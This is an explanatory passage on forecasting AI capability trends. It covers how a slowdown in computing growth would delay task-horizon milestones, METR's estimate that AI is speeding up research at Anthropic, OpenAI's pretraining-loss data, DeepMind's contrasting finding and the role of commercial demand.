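A slowdown delays a harder goal for longer because more of the progress towards it happens after the slowdown begins. If the doubling time rises from 7 months to 14, a goal three doublings away at that point arrives 21 months late, and a goal six doublings away arrives 42 months late.

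These dates already look too late. Models now have a 50% success rate on 40-hour tasks, and a work month, at about 167 hours, is only about two doublings away. Models would reach the same success rate on month-long tasks in mid-2027 at the latest pace, or by the end of that year at the seven-year average. A slowdown in computing could still slow AI, because the projected slowdown has yet to begin.

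The recent acceleration is a better test of the formula. The horizon used to double 1.7 times a year and now doubles 3.3 times. If it grew strictly in proportion to computing, a developer whose computing used to grow fourfold a year would now need it to grow about fifteenfold. But Anthropic's spending on computing grows only about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Either developers now get more progress from the same growth in computing, perhaps thanks to reasoning, or something else is contributing.

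### When AI helps with the research

AI itself could be contributing to progress. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments limit progress and that extra researchers, human or artificial, make no difference. In an appendix, they drop this assumption and model improvements in methods as depending on both computing and labour.

A hypothetical example shows how much labour growth could matter. Suppose training and experiments contribute equally to progress, and labour and computing are equally important to experiments. If computing growth halves and labour growth stays the same, the horizon grows 37.5% more slowly, rather than 50%. If AI agents also double labour growth, the horizon grows only 12.5% more slowly. If they triple it, the horizon grows faster than before, despite the slower growth in computing.

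METR looked for such an effect at Anthropic, where its staff spent eleven weeks interviewing employees and reviewing internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined score, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

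METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the rate has doubled, then without AI's help it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old rate. METR was much less certain of this share than of the acceleration itself, and thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The acceleration in the public scores is also smaller when METR includes models from all developers, at 1.4 times instead of 1.9.

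OpenAI's data also suggest an acceleration. In November 2026 the company published a record of its *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text (in this case, OpenAI's own code) after its first stage of training. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as between 2022 and 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing and data, would have suggested a slowdown. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on how long people take to do a task. But it shows only that training improved, and human researchers could have found the better methods.

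By contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Writing code faster evidently doesn't always produce better models faster. A month later, however, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, had said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

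The assumption that AI does not drive its own research was reasonable in 2025 but now looks doubtful, at least for Anthropic. If it is wrong, a slowdown in computing might delay progress by much less than Whitfill and colleagues calculated. But AI systems that do research also need computing, both to run and to test their ideas, so a severe shortage would still slow their work.

AI's role in research also makes the older datasets less relevant, because AI, unlike a solar panel, can help design its successor. Chips are the nearest precedent. Engineers used cheaper computers to design the next generation, which may be one reason progress in information technology sped up over the long run. But chipmakers still needed ever more researchers to keep up the pace. If AI can do those researchers' work, research effort could grow without more hiring, and none of the 53 cost histories covers that situation.

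### What demand adds to a forecast

Commercial demand doesn't appear in Farmer and Lafond's formula or in Lindy's law. In Whitfill and colleagues' model it matters only indirectly, because money from customers and investors buys computing. Suppose a developer's computing grows fourfold a year while revenue is rising fast, but only twofold once revenue growth slows. That is half the growth on a logarithmic scale, so a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 7.2 months. Sales figures can help predict when computing growth will slow, but not the initial doubling time or how much AI's own research would offset the slowdown.

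Strong demand makes a trend less likely to end because the money runs out, as it did for Apollo. Lindy's law gives a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years. If half of that risk comes from a loss of funding, and having paying customers halves that part, the chance falls to about 17%. Both fractions are invented, because nobody has counted how often trends end for lack of money. But even a large reduction in the funding risk would leave the other risks in place, and it wouldn't provide a date for the end of the trend.

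Demand is also a poor guide to which abilities will improve. Businesses would presumably pay a great deal for an AI model that could choose a good research direction or recognize a weak argument. As Newsroom America explains, developers have made rapid progress in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, so a model can learn from millions of attempts. Good judgment is harder to check, and its results may take years to appear. Customers can fund work on this problem, but sales figures don't show how long a solution will take.
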